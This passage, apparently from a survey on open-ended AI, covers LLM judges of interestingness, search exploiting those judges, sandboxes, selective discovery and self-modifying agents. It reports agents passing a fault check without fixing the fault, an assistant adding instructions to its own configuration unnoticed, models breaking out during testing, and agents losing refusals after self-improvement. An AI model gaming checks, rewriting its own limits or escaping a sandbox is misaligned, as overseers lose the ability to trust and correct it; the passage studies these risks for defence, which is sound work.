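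Writing the success test in code makes it quick to run, but the code may not match the description. One generated task asks the robot to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and wood and putting them in the right bins, but the robot can't pick anything up. The code counts a brick as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it then touches the bin. Fifty people who watched videos of the robot's attempts at various tasks agreed with the automatic verdicts 72.7% of the time.

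That is the only comparison with human judgment that Faldor and colleagues report, and it concerns success rather than interest. To judge interest, they rely on another language model. They adapt Enhanced POET's count of new courses created and solved by also requiring a model to find each task interesting. By this measure, OMNI-EPIC kept innovating for as long as their resources allowed them to run it, and it beat versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. The extra requirement did not change OMNI-EPIC's own count, because every task it learned passed. This is unsurprising, since a similar judge had already approved them all. If both judges made the same mistakes about what people find interesting, this measure would not reveal them.

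### Do models agree with people?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models judge the interestingness of math problems. Sixty-three crowdworkers with some college mathematics rated how interesting they found problems from American school contests, along with hand-written variants, on a scale from 0 to 100. They had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating it. Twelve language models then rated the same problems, most of them 20 times each.

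The models' ratings correlated well with people's average ratings. $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other set accounts for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. Between two random halves of the human group, it was 0.72. Averages over half the group are noisier than averages over all of it, so the best models don't necessarily understand people better than people do. The human figure is also uncertain because there were only 18 problems, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87.

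An average can hide a lot of disagreement, though. Suppose half of the raters give a problem 20 and half give it 80, while a model always gives it 50. The model has the average exactly right but doesn't match a single person. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move each rating to turn one set into the other. In this example it is 30 points. Here are some of the distances they found:

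| Compared with people's ratings | Average distance, in points |
|---|---|
| Other people's ratings | 9.5 |
| Best pool of four models | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |

Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models in the study, came closest on its own, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest away. More capable models evidently aren't automatically better at this. Pooling helped, but only when the models differed. A pool of GPT-5 and o3 still had a distance of 20.6, and adding models to the best pool tended to make it worse.

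Differences in opinion matter in an open-ended search. On Picbreeder, a picture could survive because one user liked it, even if hundreds of others would have ignored it. A judge that always returns the average opinion would throw away artifacts that a few people love, and some of those might be stepping stones.

The models' reasons also differed from people's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 participants rated how important factors such as a simple and elegant statement are in making a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". When asked 50 times, most of the models used only one or two of the options for each factor.

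Models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The $R^2$ between the two ratings was 0.47 for the average person and about 0.9 or higher for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A search guided by such a model might keep producing harder problems when people wanted more interesting ones.

The most worrying result for open-ended systems is that the models no longer predicted people's ratings well when language models had written the problems. Thirty new participants rated these problems without knowing where they came from, and found many of them interesting. Even the best judge had a correlation of only 0.34 with people ($R^2$ of about 0.11), which wasn't statistically significant. An open-ended system needs its judge to rate machine-made artifacts, so this figure is probably more relevant than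 the 0.78. However, it comes from a small pilot study, and somebody should repeat it with more problems.

Results for pictures are weaker. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) first showed 1,000 photographs to people and to GPT-4o and asked whether each was interesting. Both said yes to almost all of them. Filters based on a yes-or-no question, such as OMNI-EPIC's second judge, may therefore reject very little. In the one training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, that judge rejected one task in 23.

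Abdullahu and Grabner then asked GPT-4o which of two pictures was more interesting. They showed it each pair twice, the second time in reverse order, and dropped the 36% of cases where it chose whichever picture came second both times. On the rest, it agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time, or 73.8% where at least four out of five people agreed. If a coin toss had decided the dropped pairs, agreement over all the pairs would have been about 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a man or woman of a certain age from a certain continent made no difference to its choices in the pairs they could compare.

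### Theorems and research ideas

Contest problems and photographs are a long way from the discoveries that people hope for from open-ended AI. Newer studies look at research itself.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians single out some of its theorems by listing them as a file's main results, including them in curated lists or naming them. Gangloff paired a singled-out theorem with another from the same subfield that wasn't singled out, then measured how often a judge ranked the singled-out theorem higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

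| Judge | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features, such as the length of the proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model that sees only the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The mid-sized 2024 language model did well without being trained on these choices. When also given the proof, it matched the simple features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Combining the model with the features worked better than using either alone, so they capture partly different things. Gangloff also found that adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve predictions based on the features. That is encouraging because an open-ended system has to judge a result before anyone has used it.

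Judges do much worse on new research ideas. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had language models generate hypotheses from recent papers and asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate them. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on how new, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and whether they would adopt it. None of the ready-made judges had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any of these questions. The judges' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging the judges to use extreme scores helped only slightly.

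The results differ from those on the contest problems partly because the methods differ. Mishra and colleagues averaged many people's judgments, which cancels out individual quirks, while Bao and colleagues compared the models with one scientist's opinion at a time. Even a perfect model of average taste would do worse when compared with individuals.

Training on human ratings helped. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings and gave it pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated. In 69% of the biology pairs, it picked the idea that the scientist considered more novel, compared with 49% for the best ready-made reward model. For a rough comparison, two reviewers for the same conference agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

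Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change how accurately a model judges novelty, according to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), and the effect is larger when some of the ideas came from a language model. Of two judges, the one that was steadier on human ideas did far worse on generated ones, so an overseer who had tested them only on human ideas would have chosen the wrong judge.

### Copying past taste

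A language model learns about taste from what people have already written, so it may undervalue discoveries that change people's taste. Gangloff's results partly support this worry. The model's advantage on curated lists came from knowing which results mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks, and a new theorem can't be one of those yet.

Human raters have conservative tastes too. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. The scientists also cared much more about an idea's chance of being true than about its novelty. A model trained on such ratings will learn the same preferences. Benchmarks can have a similar bias. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), for instance, scores papers with an index based on publication metadata and tests how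 closely language models match it.

Past taste can still be a decent guide to the near future. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on citations that also worked on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't seen. This shows that taste carries over for a while. But readers a few years later still have much the same training, so the result doesn't show that the judge would have recognized an idea that took decades to be appreciated.

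When a language model's judgment of what is interesting differs from people's, the model's may be worse. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers went on to do. The agents reached only about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that the community pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions, not missed opportunities. This is probably right for most of them, but the experts belong to the community whose taste is in question, so they might also have missed a good idea.

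One option is to train the judge on results instead of opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has models predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. This approach only works where there is a benchmark, so it would be of little use to a system without an objective.

An easier precaution is to reduce the judge's influence. OMNI-EPIC discards any task its judge labels uninteresting, while OMNI leaves boring tasks a tiny chance of being chosen for training. Raising OMNI's factor from 0.001 to 0.05 in the Crafter calculation above would give boring tasks 23% of the training. Most of that would be wasted, but some of it might go to a stepping stone that the judge had mislabeled as boring.

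### Exploiting the judge

A model of interestingness is a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Zhang and colleagues warned that training a task generator to produce whatever the judge rated as interesting might stop the judge from being a good indicator of interest. Their own experiments hardly tested this risk. In Crafter, the judge sorted a fixed list of tasks, so the agent could not invent a task that only looked interesting.

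OMNI-EPIC puts a bit more pressure on its judge, because the program keeps proposing tasks until one passes. It doesn't train the generator to please the judge, but simply selecting from many candidates can have a similar effect. Suppose a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with people's, the upper limit that Bao and colleagues found for ready-made judges, and suppose both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. A search keeps the candidate that the judge rates highest. The table shows how far above average that candidate would be, in standard deviations:

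| Candidates searched | By the judge's rating | By people's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Even a weak judge is useful here, since the winner is always better than a random candidate. But the harder the search, the more the judge overrates the winner. An overseer who saw only the judge's ratings would think the system was improving almost three times as fast as it was.

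This calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the correlation stays at 0.35 among the most extreme candidates. A search can do worse than the calculation predicts if it finds an easy way to raise the rating without making the candidates more interesting. Gangloff found that mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are deep, broad and long compared with the statement. A program rewarded for those features could pad its proofs with needless steps.

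Language models seem to judge ideas too generously even when no one is trying to exploit them. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave language-model judges research questions drawn from recent papers and others written by models. The judges consistently rated the model-written questions as highly novel and favored them even more in direct comparisons, but human experts preferred the questions from the papers. Many of the model-written questions were narrow or too close to their source, which the judges often missed unless the prompt asked about it. Similarly, *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models tend to avoid calling any idea "not novel".

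So a generator's normal writing already benefits from the judge's weakness. Training the generator on the judge's scores would probably make this worse. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the citation-trained judge also served as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. This model's ideas were then rated as having more potential than those of strong language models without such training. The higher ratings could mean that the ideas improved, or that the model learned to write in a way that judges like. To find out which, people could rate a sample of the ideas or wait to see which ones work.

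Zhang and colleagues suggest repeatedly updating the judge with new human ratings. This looks promising, because Bao and colleagues' judge improved considerably after training on ratings of machine-made ideas. The updates must continue, however, because each one only teaches the judge about tricks that people have already seen. An open-ended system therefore still needs human reviewers, though they can check the judge instead of every artifact.

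An overseer could also use one judge to guide the search and a different one, with no influence on the search, to check the results. If the first judge's ratings kept rising while the second's stayed flat, that would be a sign that the search was exploiting the first judge. This would work only if the two judges were quite different. The judges used for OMNI-EPIC's extra interest requirement were too similar, and the one that measured progress approved everything that the one inside the system had let through.

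### Interesting but dangerous

Even a judge that predicted human interest perfectly and that no search could fool wouldn't be a safety measure, because people find many dangerous things interesting. For example, a new way to open any car in two seconds would fascinate most people, but it would also help thieves steal cars.

OMNI-EPIC's prompts address interest and safety separately. They define an interesting task as one that is novel, useful, creative or surprising. A different line tells the model to ensure its designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". Faldor and colleagues don't test whether that line has any effect, which would be hard to do with a small simulated robot. None of the studies of interestingness described here measured harm either, so this objection is supported only by argument.

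Filtering for interest could concentrate harmful artifacts. Suppose a system produces 10,000 artifacts and 100 of them are harmful. The judge passes 10% of the harmless ones but 30% of the harmful ones, because danger makes them more exciting. That leaves 990 harmless artifacts and 30 harmful ones. The number of harmful artifacts has fallen, but their share has risen from 1% to about 3%. If the system kept filtering this way until it filled an archive of fixed size, the archive would contain about three times as many harmful artifacts as one filled at random.

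The judge might also lower the share of harmful artifacts, if most of them were dull. Whether it raises or lowers the share probably depends on the subject. The effect hardly matters in a search for puzzles, but in chemistry or computer security, an artifact's power to do damage is often part of what makes it interesting. In those fields, the overseer needs a separate check for harm that can reject an artifact however interesting it is. If the check only subtracted points from an overall score, a poison that scored high enough for interest could still pass.

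## How can endless new tasks and abilities be contained?

A check that rejects harmful artifacts acts only after the system has made them. An overseer can also set limits beforehand on where the system acts, what it may generate, which of its own parts it may change, and how fast it may change. Most of these limits suit open-ended systems because they can be set without a goal or a judgment about what is interesting. But each has a weakness, and a strict enough limit removes both the danger and the open-endedness.

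### Where the system acts

A sandbox cuts a system off from anything it could damage. A fixed simulator is stricter because only what its rules allow can happen inside it. OMNI-EPIC, which invents tasks for a small robot, runs them all in one physics simulator, PyBullet, so the worst that can happen to the robot in any task is a simulated fall, such as from a bridge.

The task code must be contained as well as the robot. Each OMNI-EPIC task is a Python program that runs on a real computer and could delete files there, so it needs its own sandbox.

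Faldor and colleagues also regard the single simulator as a first step. They would like the algorithm to write any code, including code that installs and modifies other simulators or creates new ones. Their goal is "Darwin Completeness", the potential to generate any possible learning environment. An overseer would learn very little from knowing that such a system runs in a simulator. If the system simulated a computer network and learned to break into it, nobody would be hurt, but the skill might also work on real networks.

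Sandboxes can also leak, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. Even if a sandbox never leaks, people will want to take out what the system produces and use it. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from this step. Open-ended search in the real world is usually too expensive, so agents train in a simulation and move to reality afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest rehearsing the move with two simulators, a crude one for training and a more accurate one that stands in for reality. Researchers could test POET's walkers this way by changing some of the physical constants or rebuilding the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine. This would catch a walker that relies on unrealistically sticky ground, but not a mistake that both simulators share. It also wouldn't help with dangerous information such as a recipe for a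 virus, which the sandbox no longer contains once somebody has read it.

### What the system may generate

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behavior that people already know to be safe. How close depends on how sharply safety can change. Suppose a known behavior $x$ has a safety score $f(x)$, anything below $h$ is dangerous, and the score can fall by at most $L$ points per unit of distance. Then everything within a distance of

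$$\varepsilon=\frac{f(x)-h}{L}$$

is safe. If the known behavior is 10 points above the danger line and the score can fall by at most 2 points per unit, the system can explore up to 5 units away.

The weak point is that someone has to know $L$ in advance. Methanol has only one carbon atom fewer than ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, but small amounts of it can blind people. If distance means the number of atoms that differ, $L$ is very large and hardly any exploration is safe. More sophisticated methods estimate how uncertain each prediction is and avoid anything that would be dangerous on a pessimistic estimate, but they still assume that similar things are about equally safe.

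The overseer must also decide whether to count newly tested behaviors as known to be safe. If so, a system that takes 100 steps of length $\varepsilon$ can drift as far as $100\varepsilon$ from where it started. Otherwise, it will eventually run out of new things to try nearby.

Another approach is to set a pass mark for reproduction, called a minimal criterion. In minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017, simulated robots and mazes evolve together. A robot may reproduce once it has solved a maze, and a maze may reproduce once a robot has solved it. The system does not rank those that pass. Sheth and colleagues propose building safety constraints into systems like this. For instance, a robot might have to solve its maze without touching a wall.

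A pass mark suits open-ended search because it doesn't fix the direction of the search, but it also doesn't reward a margin of safety. A robot that misses the wall by a millimeter may have as many offspring as one that stays well clear, and its offspring are more likely to crash. The overseer can compensate by requiring more clearance than the robot needs.

Written principles can cover more than a pass mark can. They are rules that the system must never break, worded generally enough to apply to situations nobody foresaw. A language model then reasons about whether an action complies. For example, "Don't help anyone poison people" covers molecules that aren't on any list of banned substances, but applying the rule depends on how the model interprets it.

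The principle also has to stay in force, and a written principle is a weak limit if the system can rewrite it. OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted a user's emails, had lost its instruction to ask first. Sheth and colleagues cite another reported case in which OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks.

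### Reaching the good without touching the bad

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark called selective discovery to study whether a search can find what people want without ever finding what they fear. It builds on the "innovation engine" from 2015, a program that breeds pictures. For each kind of object that an image classifier can recognize, it keeps the picture that the classifier rates highest for that object.

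The overseer gives the search a list $W$ of wanted niches and a list $F$ of forbidden ones. Write $s_i(x)$ for the score of picture $x$ in niche $i$, $X$ for all the pictures the search ever tries, and $\tau$ for the threshold above which a score counts as high. The search succeeds if

$$\forall i\in W\ \exists x\in X:\ s_i(x)\ge\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall j\in F\ \forall x\in X:\ s_j(x)<\tau$$

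The search has to find a good picture for every wanted niche and must never produce a good picture for a forbidden one, even by accident. The designer has to decide which niches the search should favor for breeding.

Running a forbidden robot controller might wreck the robot, whereas a forbidden picture does no harm. The search therefore has to predict which controllers to avoid, as it does with the rule against hitting walls, because a single error is a failure.

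Suppose the search is meant to find a picture of a bicycle and must avoid pictures of cannons. It can breed new pictures from a picture of a wheelbarrow or a picture of a plain hoop. The invented percentages below are the chances that each child picture shows a bicycle or a cannon. All other children are harmless.

| Parent | Bicycle | Cannon | Chance of a bicycle before a cannon | Average number of children until either appears |
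|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelbarrow | 20% | 5% | 80% | 4 |
| Hoop | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 48 |

The hoop is safer, though about twelve times slower. But choosing it requires the numbers in the "Cannon" column, and the search can't get them by counting cannons. Counting harmless children doesn't help much either. Showing with 95% confidence that the hoop's risk is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 children without a single cannon, while the search usually needs no more than 48 to finish.

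Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using how niches relate in meaning to predict which ones are dangerous. A person or a language model could guess that a wheelbarrow is closer to a cannon than a hoop is, since both have a heavy body on wheels. Both this kind of guess and the list of forbidden niches are prior knowledge about where the danger lies. If a system invents a new kind of weapon, the list won't cover it because nobody thought to forbid that niche.

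A long search also needs very good predictions. If $p_t$ is the chance that candidate $t$ is forbidden despite the prediction, and these chances are independent, the probability of getting through $n$ candidates safely is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)$$

If each candidate carries a constant risk of 0.01%, the chance that the search stays safe is 90% after 1,000 candidates, 37% after 10,000 and almost zero after 100,000. An endless search has a chance of staying safe forever only if the risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Novelty makes this harder to achieve because it makes predictions of safety less reliable.

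### New problems and new abilities

Some systems write the problems they train on, which makes it harder to predict what they will learn. Absolute Zero, introduced by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in 2025, uses one language model to invent and solve coding problems. The model might write a short program and choose an input. A separate program then runs the code to get the correct output, which the model has to work out by reasoning. In other problems, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

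The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for inventing useful ones. It earns nothing for inventing a problem that it always or never solves. For other problems, the reward for inventing is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 and one solved in six of eight earns 0.25. This keeps the problems hard but possible, much as learning progress does.

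The system runs the code, so a wrong answer fails however persuasive it is. It also rejects programs that use some risky software packages. These checks apply to the programs, not to the model's reasoning about them. Zhao and colleagues reported that a version built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produced a worrying passage about outsmarting people.

R-Zero, a later system, also has a model invent problems, but it treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of running code to check. These answers became less reliable as the problems got harder, so the training signal was least accurate at the limit of the system's ability, where an overseer most needs it to be right.

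Checking what such a system has learned is therefore worthwhile. In automated capability discovery, a 2025 method by Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, one model acts as a scientist and invents tasks to test another model, or a copy of itself. The method keeps tasks that are interestingly different from earlier ones, judges the answers, and groups the tasks into a map of what the tested model can and can't do.

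An overseer could map the system's abilities again after each major change and look for new ones. For example, a system that designs games might need a stricter sandbox if it had learned to find security flaws. The map could also provide some of the prior knowledge that selective discovery requires, by showing which harmless abilities tend to appear alongside dangerous ones.

However, the map doesn't limit anything by itself. A blank area is weak evidence of safety because the scientist may not have thought of the right task, the judge may have misread an answer, or the model may need a better prompt. Testing for a dangerous ability means asking the model to use it, so the tests belong in a sandbox too.

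### Which parts the system may change

When a system can rewrite its own code, its designers have to decide which parts, if any, it shouldn't be able to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let coding agents change their own tools and workflow. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. But the agents couldn't change the rules for keeping an archive of agents and choosing which ones to modify next, or the hand-written step that guided each agent's search for its next improvement.

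*Hyperagents* removes the last of these restrictions. Each hyperagent has one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites agents, and the rewriting part can also rewrite itself. The rewriting part starts with little more than the instruction to "modify any part of the codebase".

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
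| Procedure for finding improvements | Partly fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |

The extra freedom made a difference outside coding. At predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0% in its median run and Hyperagents scored 71%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted by hand scored 59%, which wasn't significantly different from 71%. The starting agent also scored 0%, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format.

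In a further experiment, the researchers took hyperagents that had practiced reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. Within 50 rounds, the hyperagents had produced graders that were right 63% of the time. Transferring only the rewriting part worked almost as well, with a gain of 62 percentage points, while transferring only the task-solving part gave a gain of 10. What the hyperagents had learned about improving themselves carried over to a new subject, so an overseer can't contain that ability by confining a system to harmless subjects.

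Some parts were kept fixed for reasons other than safety. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the choice of parents fixed because letting agents change it could have required far more computation, and they list letting agents do so as future work. The Hyperagents team gives three reasons for its fixed parts: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping the runs comparable.

The researchers also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon replaced it with a rule that balanced choosing high scorers against choosing agents that had produced few children. The average test score across two subjects was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with the researchers' own rule, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

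The hyperagents readily changed the explicit incentive they were under, although they didn't beat the human design. Such changes would undermine selective discovery, which relies on the choice of parents to steer the search away from forbidden niches. An overseer using this method has to prevent the system from changing the rule for choosing parents.

### What the two teams did about safety

Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and kept records of every change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues restricted network access, let the agents edit only their own Python code, and didn't use the results for real software development. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. The Hyperagents team also limited memory and computation, kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach, and published the logs. Their agents had no general internet access but could download common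 software packages from a mirror, so that connection also has to be secure.

Neither team presents this as a complete solution. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety or robustness, the system could become more misaligned with each generation even as its score rises. The system's code could also become too complicated for people to understand. They are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe but say that larger versions could be. The Hyperagents team warns that such systems may change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems become more capable.

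Hiding the final test doesn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the scores they train on. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score on a check for a particular fault without fixing the fault, even though the agents couldn't see the checking code. Such cases were more common when agents could see it, so overseers need to limit what a system can read as well as what it can edit.

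Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring systems that include a part they can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. This is harder to design for a system with no benchmark, because the protected part needs a standard to evaluate against. Without one, it could still enforce prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting logs, but it couldn't tell whether the system was still doing anything worthwhile.

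Fixed parts may also limit how open-ended a system can be. The Hyperagents team found that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring never changed. They suggest letting the tasks, evaluators and search strategy develop too. If this works, it will remove some of the limits that make the system easier to oversee.

### Which set-ups call for stronger safeguards?

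OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all have safety policies that address the risk of AI doing its own research and development, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop rules for self-improving AI, notes that nobody has agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

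The institute defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system makes itself meaningfully more capable and uses the improved version to make further improvements. It expects this to develop gradually, through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents, so an overseer who waits for a dramatic breakthrough could wait too long. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish such a loop from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

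One possible answer comes from *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a column by the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*. It matches five levels of self-improvement with increasingly strict rules:

| What the system does | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
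| Does most of the research and development | A special license and continuous audits |
| Improves itself with no need for people | No unsupervised development, the highest level of security, and joint international evaluation |

This is one commentator's untested proposal, and its levels overlap. The Darwin Gödel Machine optimizes toward fixed benchmarks, which suggests isolation and logs, but it also proposes changes to its own structure, which suggests outside tests as well. Under a cautious reading, the stricter rules would apply, and Hyperagents would belong on the same level even though it can change more of itself.

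The column's more useful suggestion here is to divide the loop so that no single system proposes a change, makes it and judges the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both keep scoring outside the agents' control, whereas Eko, the agent on the simulated island, set its own rules and judged its own records. By this standard, Eko would need closer supervision than its harmless surroundings suggest, at least before anyone gave it more to do.

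AI companies may already be partway up this scale. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. People still directed the experiments, which limits what the system works on, but this is a weaker limit than having parts the system can't change.

### How fast the system may change

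A system can stay within all these limits and still change faster than anyone can follow. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose budgets for complexity or novelty, which restrict how much or how quickly one artifact can differ from the last. For example, a self-modifying program might be allowed to change at most 5% of its code per version.

Such a budget gives people time to inspect each change, but it doesn't limit the total change. At 5% per version, a program could replace all its code in 20 versions. The budget also treats all changes of the same size alike, although deleting a single line can switch off a safety check. An overseer could also require approval for any change to sensitive parts, however small.

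Hyperagents fixes the number of rounds, but agents can call the language model more often within each round until they run out of time. A later round can therefore involve much more work than an early one, so an overseer who wants to slow such a system down needs to limit its computation as well as its rounds.

The simplest budget limits output to what reviewers can read. If a system makes 10,000 artifacts a day and its one reviewer can read 100, capping production at 100 a day ensures that somebody reads everything. It also gives up 99% of the output, which few companies would do voluntarily.

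### Must speed, novelty and safety trade off?

Sheth and colleagues generalize from this conflict, claiming that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They define speed as how quickly the system makes new artifacts, novelty as how original these are, and safety as how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

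The claim is plausible when review is the bottleneck. Let $v$ be the number of artifacts a system makes per day, $c$ the average time it takes to review one, and $R$ the review time available. Reviewers can check everything only if

$$v\,c\le R$$

A reviewer who has 500 minutes a day and spends 5 minutes on each artifact can check 100 a day. If the artifacts become more original and take 10 minutes each to check, the system has to slow down to 50 a day, or some will go unchecked. The wheelbarrow and the hoop involved a similar trade-off as routes to a bicycle, since the safer route was much slower.

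But this inequality forces a trade-off only when $R$ is fixed and reviewers have no spare time. A better screening tool could let the same person review more artifacts, which would allow more speed and novelty without reducing safety. Some measures also improve two of these goals at once. For example, a time limit that stops a program stuck in an endless loop makes the system safer and frees the computer for other work, without reducing novelty.

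Sheth and colleagues don't prove the stronger claim or measure the three quantities against each other. Their main evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. This fits the idea that fast growth can outpace safety work, but there is no slower version of OpenClaw to compare it with. In addition, the number of users measures popularity, not how quickly the system produces new things.

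A weaker version of the claim, which is easier to defend, is that a system already making good use of a fixed set of tools and reviewers usually can't gain speed or novelty without giving something up. Designers should then say openly what they are giving up, as Sheth and colleagues also recommend. A program that breeds pictures can reasonably favor speed and novelty, because a bad picture does little damage. In drug discovery, exploring slowly and staying closer to what chemists already understand makes more sense, even if that means finding fewer surprising drugs.

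## Do agents that change themselves drift in practice?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw no harmful behavior from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but their benchmarks measured coding ability, not safety. Other researchers have measured safety directly by testing an agent before and after it changes itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for unintended, harmful changes that result from an agent's efforts to improve itself, without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data.

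Nearly all the agents in these experiments had a fixed task, such as debugging software. "Drift" usually meant they became less likely to refuse harmful requests, or more likely to do something unsafe. The results are therefore better evidence about self-modification than about systems with no objective.

### Four parts that can change

An agent can change its underlying language model, its memory, its tools or its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. Shao and colleagues tested all four, mostly with existing self-improvement methods:

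| Part that changes | How the agent improves itself | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trains on tasks it has invented | Safe answers on several benchmarks | Varied | Lower for every model |
| Memory | Saves lessons from fixing bugs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Reads records of past customers | Unsafe answers to a new customer | 0% | 71.8% on average |
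| Tools | Writes tools and reuses them | Unsafe results when reusing a tool | Not measured | 65.5% on average |
| Workflow | Rearranges its steps to code better | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The models in the first row came from Absolute Zero, which invents and solves coding problems, and AgentGen, which invents planning tasks. To see how the decline happens, Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practicing what it has failed at. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, and afterwards it did neither.

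Inventing tasks may not be what makes these models less safe. Earlier research that Shao and colleagues cite found that ordinary training on harmless examples can have the same effect. A useful comparison would be a model trained for just as long on problems written by people.

Memory can have a similar effect without any further training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another 25% of cases, the agent didn't refuse but the attack still failed.

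In the customer test, agents read records of how earlier customers had rated responses, then responded to a new customer. Many repeated whatever had earned high ratings. One medical agent, for example, told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Shao and colleagues wrote the records themselves, so the test shows that a biased memory can mislead an agent, but not that an agent would build up a biased memory on its own.

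A longer simulation comes closer to showing that. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and saved its own experiences, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed, so an overseer watching the trend would have had no warning. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

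Memory can also go wrong without any ratings, as Eko's false note about throwing blocks shows.

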